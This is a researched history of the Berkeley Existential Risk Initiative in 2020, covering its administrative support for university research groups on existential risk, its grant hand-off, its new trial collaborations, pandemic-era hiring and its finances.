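# The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative in 2020: supporting university groups through the pandemic

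## What BERI was before 2020 and why university researchers used it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Researchers study possible causes such as engineered pandemics, environmental collapse and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and many of these researchers work at universities.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US public charity that gives these university researchers free administrative and practical help. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI safety researcher, founded it in 2017, according to *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Despite its name, BERI does not belong to the University of California, Berkeley. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of its first funders, gave two reasons for keeping it separate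 in *March 2017* (2017), a note on a $14,838 grant: an independent charity could help several organizations, and it could act faster than an office inside a university.

Later that year, BERI (2017) told a larger funder in a proposal that its mission was to improve "human civilization's long-term prospects for survival and flourishing". Critch ran BERI as a volunteer and wanted to spend at most one day a week on it. A part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant and a few contractors did the rest of the work. BERI called its standing arrangement with a research group a collaboration. The group asked for services, purchases or staff, and BERI provided them without charge.

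BERI had three established collaborators by the end of 2019. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), founded in 2016, has its headquarters at UC Berkeley and branches at Michigan and Cornell. It works on what CHAI (2020) called the problem of control, which is how people can keep control of very capable AI systems. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), an interdisciplinary center at Cambridge, studies risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilization. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and that closed in 2024. Its philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists worked on big-picture questions about humanity's future.

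BERI and the groups it helped belonged to a small circle, and the people offering help had often experienced the problem while working in a university group. Critch was also a research scientist at CHAI, and Kyle Scott, whom the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) counted among the staff core to its operations, left Oxford for BERI in 2017.

### Why a group with money could still be slow

A research group with a large grant may not be able to buy what it needs directly, because the grant usually goes to the university, which is the legal employer and buyer. The head of the group can decide what the money is for but may have no power to sign the contract.

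FHI is the best-documented case. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, at the time the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. According to Sandberg (2024), *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, much of the money went unspent because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later froze hiring altogether, though not until 2020. On another occasion, an FHI administrator had to read and write 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Sandberg worked at FHI and warns that his history is not unbiased. His account is good evidence that a well-funded group can be unable to spend its money, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens elsewhere.

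Hiring is the first of the delays. To hire someone, a university group might have to write a job description, get the department to approve the budget, wait for the personnel office to advertise the post, interview candidates, and then wait for the personnel office to draw up a contract. These steps make sense for a three-year post, but for a month's work they can take longer than the work itself. BERI avoids them by becoming the employer and signing its own contract with the person, who then works with the group. BERI argued in 2017 that a small charity could also try out several contractors on short projects before committing to one, which large institutions find hard.

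Purchasing has its own rules, as in these examples from two institutions that were not BERI collaborators. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which is separate from the UC Berkeley campus, mainly procurement staff can make purchasing contracts, under Berkeley Lab's *Procurement of Goods and Services* (2018). A scientist there who wants a software subscription must wait for every required review before accepting the vendor's terms. Berkeley Lab's *Before You Buy* applies the same rule to free trials that automatically become paid subscriptions. At the University of Colorado, departments may buy goods and services under $10,000 without outside approval, but between $10,000 and $100,000 they normally need two quotes and a purchasing agent's review. Much of what a small research group buys would cost less than $10,000. For a cheap monthly subscription, the obstacle is more likely to be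 the vendor's terms or a supplier that the university does not deal with.

Here BERI takes out the subscription or pays the supplier itself, and the group uses what it buys. By 2023 the common requests had become fairly ordinary. *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators* (elizabethcooper and sawyer, 2023) lists equipment, software, food and an Uber account alongside expert research support.

Paying contractors abroad is also awkward. To take another hypothetical example, a university that wants to pay a programmer in another country may have to establish that the programmer is not legally an employee, collect tax forms, register a new supplier and arrange a foreign transfer. BERI must also follow the law, but it can pay the programmer from its own accounts, and its small staff mainly handles requests like this.

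BERI spends money that donors give to it, and cannot free money already stuck in a university account. In July 2017, for example, Open Philanthropy gave BERI $403,890. The sum matches two lines of BERI's proposed budget for the next year and a half: $162,490 for core staff, who run BERI itself, and $241,400 for contractors to work with CHAI. Open Philanthropy made the grant because it had the impression that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend flexibly on technical and administrative support, according to its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017), which cites no study on this point.

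By January 2019 BERI's services had expanded somewhat beyond errands, and that month Open Philanthropy added $250,000 so that BERI could hire machine learning engineers for CHAI. This time professors and students had persuaded the funder, in conversation, that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support.

### A research assistant at two days' notice

Sawyer Bernath, who has run BERI since 2020, later gave a short list of what the charity does in *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* (Bernath, 2022). One item is hiring a research assistant for a month at two days' notice. Bernath gives no other details, so the days and details that follow are illustrative, pieced together from BERI's descriptions of its work.

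Suppose a researcher at CHAI realizes on Monday that a paper due in a month needs its data checked, and she knows a graduate who could do it. She writes to her contact at BERI, and BERI decides whether the job serves its mission. In 2017 Critch vetted every request himself, asking how much the task mattered and whether somebody else could do it. BERI and the graduate sign a one-month contract on Tuesday, and the graduate starts work on Wednesday. The university is not a party to the contract, so no university office has to approve the appointment.

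From then on, the researcher sets the tasks and judges the results, while BERI handles the contract and the pay. At the end of the month the graduate bills BERI, which pays from donations at no cost to CHAI. The money comes either from general support, which BERI may spend on any of its work, or from donations given for the CHAI collaboration.

*BERI is Hiring*, a 2024 post by the charity's deputy director, supports this account of the division of labor. It describes the employees and contractors outside the core staff as embedded in the research groups, with no role in running BERI. The deputy director spent about 35% of her working time directly supporting the groups, including running hiring rounds and processing payments. The arrangement looked much the same in 2017, when Smitha Milli, a student who had built and managed CHAI's website, could email requests directly to BERI's web developer,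 who usually finished them the same day.

Hiring someone in two days is only realistic when the researcher already has a candidate in mind, since an open search would take BERI weeks too. A one-month contract also limits the risk, because it soon ends by itself if the assistant turns out badly. It is shorter than BERI's ordinary trial in 2017, when the standard policy was to try people out on small projects, typically for two months, before giving them larger ones. However, universities advertise posts and collect quotes partly to prevent favoritism and waste, and a group that hires through BERI relies on BERI's judgment instead of those checks.

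BERI's first recorded jobs were small. In 2017 CHAI held its first workshop, at short notice and outside working hours, when Berkeley's own staff were not available to help set up. BERI hired an event coordinator, Roxanne Heston. Gianna Kone, the Berkeley administrator who worked with her, called the help extremely useful and said that Heston was there when nobody else could be. Kone's and Milli's praise comes from testimonials that BERI chose for a funding application, so it is weak evidence of the charity's value, but it does show that researchers got somebody to do the task and fewer interruptions to their own work. An anonymous researcher who answered a BERI survey in January 2022 put it more strongly, describing "straightforward help with processes that are otherwise incredibly painful or impossible".

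### The grants program and its hand-off

BERI also made grants, which differed from its collaborations in that the recipient got the money and did its own hiring and buying. BERI announced its grants program on 25 September 2017 with two grants of $100,000 each, according to Rice's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2018). One went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that does research on AI safety, and the other to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies.

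In December 2017 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to work on existential risk, gave the program about $5 million, more than twelve times the Open Philanthropy grant of five months earlier. BERI soon made larger grants, including $800,000 in January 2018 to help the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, buy a permanent venue.

The grants in Rice's timeline, which ends in April 2018, total about $1.4 million, of which $1 million went to the Center for Applied Rationality. Critch had co-founded that center and had once been a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to his biography on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's website. Such ties were hard to avoid in so small a field, but they made oversight of the grants a real concern. A separate body, the BERI Support Fund, was created in January 2018 to add oversight.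 In the timeline, Rice asks how it would do this, which seems a fair question.

Individuals could also apply. In 2018 BERI opened a round of "Project Grants" with a budget of $750,000 and a deadline of 30 June. A person working full time could receive up to $300,000 a year, including at most $150,000 in salary, and both limits were reduced proportionally for part-time work. An anonymous committee of at least three people was to rank the proposals and fund them from the top until the money ran out. BERI accepted that projects might fail, but it kept the right to ask for the money back from a grantee who had made no strong effort and had learned little of value. One reader objected that the threat of repayment could undo the financial security that made the grants attractive. BERI replied that it would rarely ask for repayment, and offered regular check-ins to anyone worried about this.

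By 27 August 2019 BERI had announced that it would hand over the larger part of this work, its role in Tallinn's grants to charitable organizations, to "one or more other teams and/or processes" separate from BERI. Griffes (2019) copied the announcement's main passage to the EA Forum that day in *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*. BERI gave no reason in that passage, but said that Critch would oversee the hand-off and would probably go on advising Tallinn independently. Individual grants tied to a collaboration would continue. BERI had not yet decided whether to ask Tallinn for money for another open competition.

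By 9 September a successor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), was running part of Tallinn's grantmaking for organizations, and it took applications until 4 October. It started with a grant of about $2 million from BERI's program for organizations, which Tallinn had funded. Critch set up SFF with Tallinn's support, so the donor and the chief adviser stayed the same when the work moved there.

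BERI kept the collaborations. In November 2019 Open Philanthropy committed a further $705,000 over two years to BERI's work with CHAI, including one year of pay for machine learning researchers. The collaborations had always cost less than the grants program. In May 2020 BERI valued all its help to groups at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge since 2017 at just over $1 million, about a fifth of what Tallinn had given the grants program in a single month. At the end of 2019 the collaborations were most of BERI's remaining work, and the rest of the grants program would end in 2020.

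## From grants to collaborations: the January plan and the first open applications

For 2020, BERI planned to concentrate almost entirely on its collaborations with CHAI, CSER and FHI, wind down its grants program, and cut its core staff to between 1 and 1.5 full-time employees before the end of the year. Gertler (2020) reported the plan in the January edition of *EA Organization Updates*, a monthly digest of news from effective altruism organizations.

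The digest links the staff cut to the narrower scope and gives no other reason. That reason is easy to believe, because BERI had been handing over its part in Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking since August 2019, and every grant it no longer made meant one less proposal to judge and one less recipient to track. The pandemic was almost certainly not the reason. The same digest included a podcast about what was still called "the 2019-nCoV coronavirus" and the Centre for Effective Altruism's announcement of four conferences for the year, in Berlin, Singapore, Canberra and New York.

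Charities that had received Tallinn's money through BERI lost an intermediary but not necessarily his support. In the announcement that Griffes copied in 2019, BERI said it understood that Tallinn would keep funding work on existential risk through other grantmakers. Individuals were worse off, because BERI had accepted applications directly from them in 2018, while SFF could at first pay only charities. A researcher working alone therefore had to found a charity or find one willing to act as sponsor. BERI's collaborations were a poor substitute, because they provided services instead of money and served people with a link to a university.

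### A new director and a smaller staff

BERI also changed leaders around this time. The EA Forum's entry on BERI says that Sawyer Bernath has run the charity since 2020, citing Critch's February 2020 post "Board and Staff Changes". *Sawyer Bernath*, a biography on the website of the AI safety organization FAR.AI, lists him as executive director from 2019 to 2024. Both could be right if Bernath took the job late in 2019 and Critch announced it in February. The 2020 date seems safer because it is based on a post from the time.

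Bernath had a physics degree and had been a production manager at Research Electro Optics, then head of production at Modular Robotics. BERI's daily work was contracts, purchases and payments, and someone who had run production would have known a good deal about getting things ordered and delivered. Critch stayed on BERI's board alongside Bernath and continued to advise on Tallinn's grants through SFF, so the two halves of the old BERI now had different people in charge.

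BERI seems to have made the staff cut. It reports that its full-time core staff grew from one person to two in 2023, and the starting figure of one matches the lower end of the 2020 target. But that figure excludes part-time staff, and it is better evidence about 2022 than about December 2020.

### The call of 6 May

On 6 May 2020 BERI invited applications from new groups. *BERI seeking new collaborators* (sawyer, 2020), posted on the EA Forum, offered free services to "a wider set of university-affiliated groups and projects". Members of research groups could apply, and so could individual researchers, provided they were working on "long-termist" projects, meaning projects intended to improve the long-run future of humanity. BERI asked readers who did not qualify to pass the call on to people who might. Applications were due by 30 June.

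BERI pointed to its record of giving more than $1 million in support since 2017, or roughly $300,000 a year for Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge combined. A prospective applicant could not tell from this figure how much more research had got done as a result.

BERI added in the call that it was "standing ready to help people try out new ways of getting things done", particularly in light of COVID-19. It did not specify which ways, which was probably sensible in early May, when few research groups could have known what they would need by the autumn.

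Expansion was already on BERI's agenda before universities closed their buildings. In January, Open Philanthropy had recommended a grant of $150,000 in general support to help BERI establish new collaborations, which suggests that the pandemic did not force BERI to change course when it made the call. The January plan named only three groups and restricted what BERI would do, but it left room to do the same work for more people. COVID-19 gave BERI another reason to offer its help and perhaps gave researchers another reason to accept it.

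### The six trial groups

BERI announced the results in its news for July. It had chosen six new collaborators, each on a trial basis:

- Phil Thomas's Autonomous Learning Laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst
- Anca Dragan's InterACT Lab at UC Berkeley
- Joe Halpern and Meir Friedenberg of Cornell University
- Sarah Kreps and Baobao Zhang, also of Cornell
- the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI)
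- Yale Effective Altruism, for discussion groups on existential risk

The new groups brought BERI's active collaborators to nine, including CHAI, CSER and FHI. All the new groups were in the United States, whereas two of the three established ones were in England.

They also varied in kind. Two were laboratories and two were pairs of named researchers. Yale Effective Altruism was the least like a research collaboration, because BERI was to support discussion groups there, which serve more to interest people in a subject than to produce papers about it. The call was open to "groups and projects" as well as researchers, so Yale was eligible, but it presumably needed much less than a machine learning laboratory.

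At least three of the six were close to people BERI already knew. Dragan was a professor at CHAI, BERI's oldest collaborator. Halpern worked at Cornell, where CHAI had a branch, and in the same month CHAI listed one of his conference papers in its news. Yale Effective Altruism belonged to the movement on whose forum BERI had advertised. Such connections are to be expected when a small charity posts a call on a single website. The open applications brought in universities where BERI had no established collaborator, such as Stanford, Yale and Massachusetts, but on this evidence they were less successful at reaching researchers with no previous connection to the small group already in the field.

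### From application to lasting collaboration

Groups applied, BERI chose among them, the chosen groups began a trial, and a successful trial could become what BERI called a "main collaboration". The application and trial steps are fairly clear, but it is harder to establish how BERI chose groups and how a trial became a main collaboration.

Applicants needed a university affiliation and a long-termist project, but the call included no rule for choosing among those who met both conditions. BERI named the six groups it had accepted without saying how many had applied or why it preferred these. Critch's two 2017 questions about single requests would also make sense for a whole group, but the call does not mention them. For the next round in 2021, BERI promised its services to "winning applicants", which suggests that it expected to turn some people down.

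SERI's trial began in August 2020, at most two months after applications closed. A group on trial could ask for roughly the same support as an established collaborator, if BERI's 2021 offer is a guide. The free services in that offer, described in *EA Organization Updates* (Gertler, 2021), were much the same mix of purchases, travel and expert help that BERI listed in 2023.

A trial let BERI find out how much work a group would bring and whether its requests served the mission, without promising years of support. The group could find out whether an outside charity was useful to it. Many researchers had never had anyone to ask for this kind of help, and those who had spent years working around a purchasing office might need time to notice which workarounds were no longer necessary. But a trial is a weak basis for long plans. A laboratory could safely use one to buy software, but building a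 two-year project around an engineer whom BERI might stop paying would be risky.

SERI is the only one of the six known to have become a main collaboration by May 2021. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists $60,000 for SERI, for "general-purpose support" through BERI, with a payout date of 2 April. BERI said that with this donation it would convert the trial into a main collaboration, and that it had not done this with any group before. By then, the trial had lasted about eight months.

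The more plausible explanation is that BERI and SERI had already decided the trial was working, and the grant only allowed them to act on that decision. Somebody had to apply for the grant, and would have been unlikely to do so if the arrangement were going badly. The other possibility is that the trial became permanent simply because somebody agreed to pay for it. In practice the difference is small, because BERI had no large reserve to spend on SERI indefinitely, so even a good trial might not have become permanent without a donor.

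BERI's fundraising also suggests that a trial was a much smaller commitment than a main collaboration. In late 2020, according to *EA Organization Updates* (2020), BERI asked the public for $50,000 to support new trials in 2021, less than the Long-Term Future Fund gave for SERI alone. Split among six more groups, that sum would have given each a little over $8,000. BERI could also draw on other money, so these figures are not a budget.

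One case is too few to establish a rule. SERI being first does not mean that the other five groups had failed. They may have needed less help, found no donor, or been content to go on as they were.

### Nine groups and fewer staff

The plan seems inconsistent at first glance, because BERI intended to shrink its core staff and then tripled the number of groups that staff had to serve.

BERI could employ more people for its collaborators while its core staff shrank, partly because the people who did the research were not core staff.

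Ending the grants also spared BERI the difficult task of deciding in advance whether an applicant's project deserved a six-figure sum. In a collaboration, BERI makes one large decision, whether to accept the group. Later decisions are mostly small, such as whether to buy a software subscription, and a mistaken purchase wastes only its price. The open call reduced the work further by collecting the applications into one round, so that a tiny staff could consider them together.

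However, a research group may make small requests every week, and every contractor it finds needs an agreement and regular payment. A grantmaker may have little left to do on a grant once it has sent the money and the recipient has reported on it. Nine busy groups could easily take more of the core staff's time than a handful of large grants, so the plan depended on how much the new groups would ask for.

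Most of the new groups probably asked for little at first. Two researchers at Cornell cannot generate as many requests as an institute the size of FHI, and tripling the number of groups did not triple the number of people. Later figures are consistent with this. When BERI surveyed its collaborators in January 2022, it had 14 university collaborations, and 47 of the 58 people it wrote to had received its help in 2021. That is between three and four people per collaboration, although BERI may have helped others it did not survey.

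BERI's later growth is the best evidence that nine groups were manageable. At the planned staffing level, each full-time core employee would have had six to nine groups. By the beginning of 2024, BERI had 37 groups and two full-time core staff, or more than 18 groups per employee. These ratios don't measure how long researchers waited for an answer, and some of the 37 groups may have asked for very little. But BERI kept adding groups much faster than core staff for years after 2020, which it would have been unlikely to do if the first expansion had overwhelmed it.

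Some of BERI's core work did not depend on how many groups it served. Its *Transparency* page lists tax filings for every year and annual reports from 2020 onward. It also lists audited accounts for 2020, whereas the 2019 accounts had received only a review, which is a lighter check. BERI needed these documents whether it served three groups or nine, so serving more groups made each one cheaper to support. The same is true of payroll, insurance and bank accounts, which a charity needs before it can hire its first contractor.

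The plan's main weakness was that it depended on very few people. BERI had one full-time employee, so an illness or a resignation could have held up contracts and payments for nine groups at once, and those groups had come to BERI because they needed help quickly. Adding collaborators made such an interruption more harmful, even if the everyday work remained manageable. BERI advertised for a deputy director in July 2022, when it had at least five more collaborations than in the summer of 2020.

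## What BERI did for research groups during the pandemic

BERI's three established collaborators left their offices in the spring of 2020 because of the pandemic. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) tightened its precautions a little before the rest of Oxford did, and everyone there was soon working from home, according to its first-quarter update. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) also went fully remote, using video calls and Slack. It considered itself fortunate that its researchers could do much of their work this way, and by September it was planning a socially distanced return to the office.

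The groups put their events online too. In June CHAI held its first virtual workshop, a two-day meeting on reducing existential risk from advanced AI. Gertler reported 150 attendees. The workshop had grown every year, from 30 people in 2017 to 90 in 2019, according to *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020), a review of CHAI's first four years by its faculty director. A little over half of the 2020 participants said the workshop had led them to make significant changes to their work. Meeting online probably helped attendance, since nobody had to travel to California. But CHAI picked participants from people recommended by earlier participants, so attendance also depended on how many people it invited.

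Members of FHI's Research Scholars Programme, a two-year paid program for early-career researchers, opened applications for FHI's first Summer Research Fellowship. The fellowship brought in 26 researchers, who all worked remotely, and ended on 21 August. CSER had hosted four visiting researchers in summer 2019 and looked into a remote version for 2020. In November it held its third major international conference, which took place online.

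None of the groups credited BERI with a part in these events, but this is only weak evidence that it had none, because research groups rarely use their newsletters to thank whoever paid for software. Unlike CHAI's first workshop in 2017, an online workshop does not need an event coordinator on site. BERI's help with travel and events was less useful while people weren't travelling, but its ability to hire people was at least as useful as before, and a new research assistant working from home could live almost anywhere.

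BERI could pay for a video subscription, but it could do little to replace in-person contact. CHAI's graduate students thought the informal side of their training, such as mentoring one another and talking to people in the larger AI laboratory around them, was even more important than the formal side. Until the pandemic, they had shared a new 14,000-square-foot facility at Berkeley with that laboratory.

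### Engineers and visiting researchers

BERI listed its work for the year in a public appeal for donations in late 2020. A prospective donor summarized the main items on the EA Forum, and most of them involved hiring people.

BERI continued to employ two machine learning research engineers at CHAI. Such engineers write and run the software for experiments. They build simulated tasks, train AI systems on them and check that the results hold up when the training is repeated. The two engineers worked alongside CHAI's researchers, who presumably directed their work, as was usual in BERI's collaborations. Open Philanthropy had funded such posts since 2019, so they were not a response to the pandemic.

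The summary does not name the two engineers or their projects, but CHAI's papers from the period suggest why the center wanted engineers. In *Adversarial Policies*, a 2020 conference paper, Adam Gleave and five colleagues studied AI systems that control simulated bodies. The systems seemed robust under other methods of testing, but the researchers found a serious way to make them fail. Finding such a failure requires training an opponent against the system, usually many times with different settings, and someone has to write and maintain the code. A doctoral student can do this, but then has less time to design the next experiment. BERI's engineers may not have worked on this paper, and Russell does not credit them with it.

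BERI's most senior hires of the year were Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart, who joined the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) as visiting senior research fellows. BERI also hired a small team of research staff to support them. GovAI, then part of FHI, studies how governments, companies and other institutions should manage AI. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $450,000 for GovAI, to be paid through BERI. The grant was for general support, but GovAI intended to use it for a visit by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher. Open Philanthropy did not name any of the three. The senior researchers were almost certainly Trager and Barnhart, since BERI hired two people at that level for GovAI and the grant was paid through BERI. The postdoctoral researcher was probably one of the supporting team.

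This arrangement separated three roles that a university normally combines. Open Philanthropy supplied the money, BERI was the employer, and GovAI was the host. GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, was its director at the time. A visiting fellow would ordinarily agree on a research program with the host, and senior fellows need less direction than research assistants, so "directed" may be too strong for GovAI's role.

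BERI paid Trager and Barnhart, but what they worked on during the visit is less clear. Trager probably worked on topics in his field. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which he now co-directs, describes him in its online biography, *Robert Trager*, as an expert on diplomacy and the international governance of new technologies. He is also GovAI's lead on international governance. GovAI still lists Barnhart as an affiliate, although she has since become a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. Both kept a connection with GovAI for years after BERI hired them, which is modest evidence in favor of the visit, though people with their interests might well have worked with GovAI anyway.

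BERI also supported research on European AI strategy and policy "in association with CSER". It is unclear from this phrase whether BERI employed the researcher, paid a contractor or covered the costs of somebody at Cambridge. But the wording suggests that the work was not simply a CSER project, because BERI described the engineers and the GovAI fellows more directly, as people it employed or hired.

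CSER did work on the subject that year. Between May and September it made a submission to the European Commission, which was considering rules for high-risk uses of AI. The Commission had proposed mandatory conformity assessments, in which an independent testing center checks that a product meets the legal requirements. CSER mainly recommended keeping this proposal without weakening it, and defended the idea on technical, policy, practical and ethical grounds. It also suggested specific requirements for the assessments to cover. CSER did not mention BERI when it described the work, so BERI's money may have supported this submission or something else.

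### The hiring freezes at Oxford and Cambridge

An outside employer should be most useful to a research group during a hiring freeze, and both Oxford and Cambridge froze hiring in 2020. But the evidence that Oxford's freeze led GovAI to hire through BERI is poor, partly because FHI faced two different freezes.

Oxford's pandemic hiring freeze applied to all internally funded posts across the university and was to last 12 months, according to *University staff applicants not informed of hiring freeze before applying*, a 2020 article in the student newspaper Cherwell. Departments had to pause any recruitment in progress unless they had already made an offer. They could create a new research post only for "overwhelming operational imperatives" or a few other reasons, such as safety or a legal requirement.

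The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) probably suffered less from this than most of the university, because it depended heavily on donations. It still invited applications for about eight salaried places on the Research Scholars Programme until 14 September, and advertised research posts at GovAI until 19 October, at every level from researcher to senior research fellow.

The Faculty of Philosophy, FHI's home within Oxford, imposed the other freeze, which stopped FHI from raising money as well as hiring. Sandberg's history of the institute dates this freeze to 2020. The Oxford Times article on FHI's closure, *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*, gives the same date but takes it from Sandberg, so it doesn't independently confirm it.

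A former FHI employee who writes on the EA Forum as jtm remembered it slightly differently. According to jtm, FHI had the money to hire but couldn't from early 2021, because its relations with the faculty had broken down. jtm thought their own job offer had come in late 2020, and knew that the Research Scholars Programme had tried and failed to recruit a new cohort in January 2021. When another reader suggested that this was just Oxford's pandemic hiring freeze, jtm disagreed, because the Global Priorities Institute was still recruiting and was in the same faculty and offices. jtm admitted to knowing little beyond conversations with colleagues and occasional emails. But the comparison is a good one, because a university-wide freeze should have affected both institutes.

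Both dates can be right if the faculty acted near the end of 2020 and FHI's staff felt the effects in the new year. In that case the faculty's freeze came too late to explain much of BERI's hiring in 2020. BERI had already hired Trager and Barnhart when it made its fundraising appeal, and GovAI had been advertising posts of the same rank through Oxford only weeks earlier. Neither Cherwell nor jtm connects a freeze with BERI.

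GovAI would have had a reason to use BERI without a hiring freeze. It wanted two senior people for a visit, with a small staff to help them, and universities are slow to set up several temporary posts at once even in a normal year. The pandemic may have strengthened that reason, and BERI's help would have become more valuable in 2021, when FHI could no longer hire for itself.

Cambridge's hiring freeze looked stricter as written. The university paused non-essential recruitment in April and later extended the restrictions to 31 July 2021, according to Varsity's *University extends staff hiring freeze until August 2021*. The rules covered permanent and temporary posts, and extensions of existing contracts. Yet CSER welcomed five new postdoctoral researchers and a senior research associate between May and September, and three more staff by December. It may have chosen some of them before April,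 or the university may have made exceptions for posts with outside funding.

Administrators were harder to get. In its report for the first months of the year, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) said it would start recruiting more administrative support "as soon as we are able", and a new administrative assistant had joined by December. BERI existed to fill gaps like this, but its known work with CSER that year was on European policy.

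### Contractors and specialist services

BERI's appeal also included $250,000 for contracted researchers and research assistants and $170,000 for more specialized help. Both figures come from the donor's summary, which does not give the period they cover or distinguish money spent from money budgeted. They are most likely 2020 spending, because the other items on the list were things BERI had already done and BERI used the same post to review much of its year. They were not a budget for the requested donations, since BERI was trying to raise only $50,000. BERI's published annual report and audited accounts for 2020 are better sources for the exact totals.

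If BERI spent both sums in 2020, the total was $420,000, compared with an earlier average of roughly $300,000 a year for all its help to university groups. That would be a large increase for a charity that was cutting its core staff. The total may also leave out some of BERI's most expensive people. The $250,000 cannot include the whole cost of the visit, because the GovAI grant alone was nearly twice that, but it could include the months that fell in 2020. It is also unclear whether the CHAI engineers count as contracted researchers.

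The $250,000 also covered independent research groups, which could not have applied to BERI's open call in May. These groups don't have to work around a university personnel office, but they may be too small to have anyone who knows how to employ people.

At an illustrative rate of $50 an hour for a research assistant, BERI could buy 5,000 hours of help with $250,000, or about two and a half people working full time for a year. Split among a dozen projects, that would give each one about ten weeks of full-time help. A senior contractor would cost much more, but the money could still make a real difference to individual papers, though it would not transform an institute as large as FHI.

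The $170,000 paid for productivity coaches, software engineers, copy editors, graphic designers and other specialists. A research group rarely needs any of these people full time. A copy editor, for example, might spend two days on a report and then have nothing to do for a month. BERI could share specialists among its collaborators and pay only for the hours each group used. It could also keep track of who had done good work, so the next group didn't have to start its own search.

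Some of CSER's work called for specialists. In 2020, CSER worked with two outside artists to turn a study of 20 emerging issues in bioengineering into a comic in English and Spanish. The researchers probably could not have drawn it themselves. CSER did not say that BERI paid the artists.

Coaching is the most surprising item. A productivity coach helps a researcher plan work and keep to the plan, which might matter more to someone who has suddenly lost the routine of an office. A university purchasing officer could reasonably ask whether coaching is a research expense. The same question applies to BERI, since donors were paying. The total does not show how much BERI spent on coaching or whether the researchers who received it finished more work.

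### COVID-19 assistance and BERI's own work

BERI also told donors that it had "combined immediate COVID-19 assistance with long-term benefits". The summary gives no example, and the phrase could mean two quite different things.

In its May call, BERI had offered help with new ways of working. A decent microphone or a subscription to a shared workspace would have been useful in April 2020 and remained useful after the offices reopened.

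BERI may instead have supported work on the pandemic itself, in the hope that it would also prepare people for worse ones. FHI had several such projects. A group that included members of its Research Scholars Programme launched EpidemicForecasting.org, and its biosecurity researchers helped set up a study of diagnostic testing that would begin in Oxford. FHI staff also advised the British and Czech governments. At CSER, Lalitha Sundaram volunteered with a team that built a COVID-19 testing facility in five weeks, and her colleagues wrote about the ethics of using AI in an emergency.

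The second reading seems somewhat more likely, because BERI listed the item among research projects and hires, and "assistance" with long-term benefits is an odd way to describe office equipment. A forecasting project would fit the phrase well, since it helps governments during one epidemic and leaves behind methods, and people who know how to use them, for the next. But neither FHI nor CSER named BERI as a supporter when describing their pandemic work, so BERI can't safely be credited with any particular project.

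BERI probably had to change its own work less than the groups it served did. It was already helping Oxford and Cambridge remotely, and contracts, payments and software subscriptions can be handled from anywhere. BERI took inquiries about its 2020 call by email and in comments on the EA Forum. It also had very few core staff to move out of an office.

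## Who paid in 2020, and what evidence there is that the help mattered

BERI charged research groups nothing for its help in 2020, so donors paid for all of it. The largest donors usually chose which group would benefit, and BERI could not then spend that money on another group.

Open Philanthropy had designated its $705,000 from November 2019 for work with CHAI and its $450,000 for GovAI's visiting researchers. In December 2020, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) added $247,000 for the CHAI collaboration (CHAI, 2020).

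General support was scarcer. Open Philanthropy had given $150,000 of it in January 2020 with new collaborations in mind, though BERI could spend it on payroll or insurance. Late in the year, BERI asked the public for another $50,000 to support new trials in 2021. On 1 December, the annual charity day Giving Tuesday, it received over $46,000. CHAI announced that figure too and didn't mention the appeal, but the appeal was open at the time, so BERI had probably raised most of its target in one day.

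BERI's smaller donors are harder to identify than its large ones, because BERI names donors only with their explicit permission and combines the rest in one line for each year. By July 2022 it had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn, more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy and more than $1.6 million from SFF, according to the EA Forum's entry on BERI. SFF was itself distributing Tallinn's money, so BERI was relying on two fortunes for all three amounts.

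### Income and spending in 2020

BERI took in $1,951,993 in 2020 and spent $2,804,516, according to tax data republished by Siviq, a website that tracks the finances of US nonprofits. It covered the $852,523 difference from savings. This was normal for BERI, which had received most of Tallinn's money in 2017 and had been paying it out ever since, with larger deficits in 2018 and 2019.

BERI spent $1,555,319 on grants in 2020, about 55% of its total spending, even though it was supposed to be leaving grantmaking that year. Closing the program evidently meant paying out a lot of money first. The program continued into 2021, when BERI gave $531,227 to one organization to regrant and was still administering three project grants from 2018.

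Excluding grants, BERI spent about $1.25 million in 2020. Salaries and benefits for core and collaboration staff came to $425,328. Everything else came to $823,869, which is large enough to include the $420,000 for contractors and specialists in BERI's appeal. BERI's total spending, including grants, was more than double the $1.25 million, so using it as the cost of BERI's services would overstate that cost.

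The awards and the yearly income do not match, because a charity may record a grant in a different year from the donor's announcement. Open Philanthropy's two awards of 2019 came to $955,000, but BERI recorded only $860,147 in contributions from all donors that year, so at least some of the money must have entered the accounts in another year. SFF's $247,000, which CHAI announced on 20 December 2020, could be in the accounts for either 2020 or 2021.

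BERI's filing for 2021 shows more clearly what it bought. BERI paid $1,072,313 for outside services, mostly contractors, including $160,885 to Robert Trager, one of GovAI's visiting fellows. Information technology, travel and office expenses together came to less than $130,000. Most of the money went on people's time, though BERI's purchases for researchers may have saved them a lot of irritation.

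About 100 of those people worked outside the United States. BERI spent roughly $532,000 on them, or a little over $5,000 each. That average suggests many small jobs, which universities find awkward to arrange abroad.

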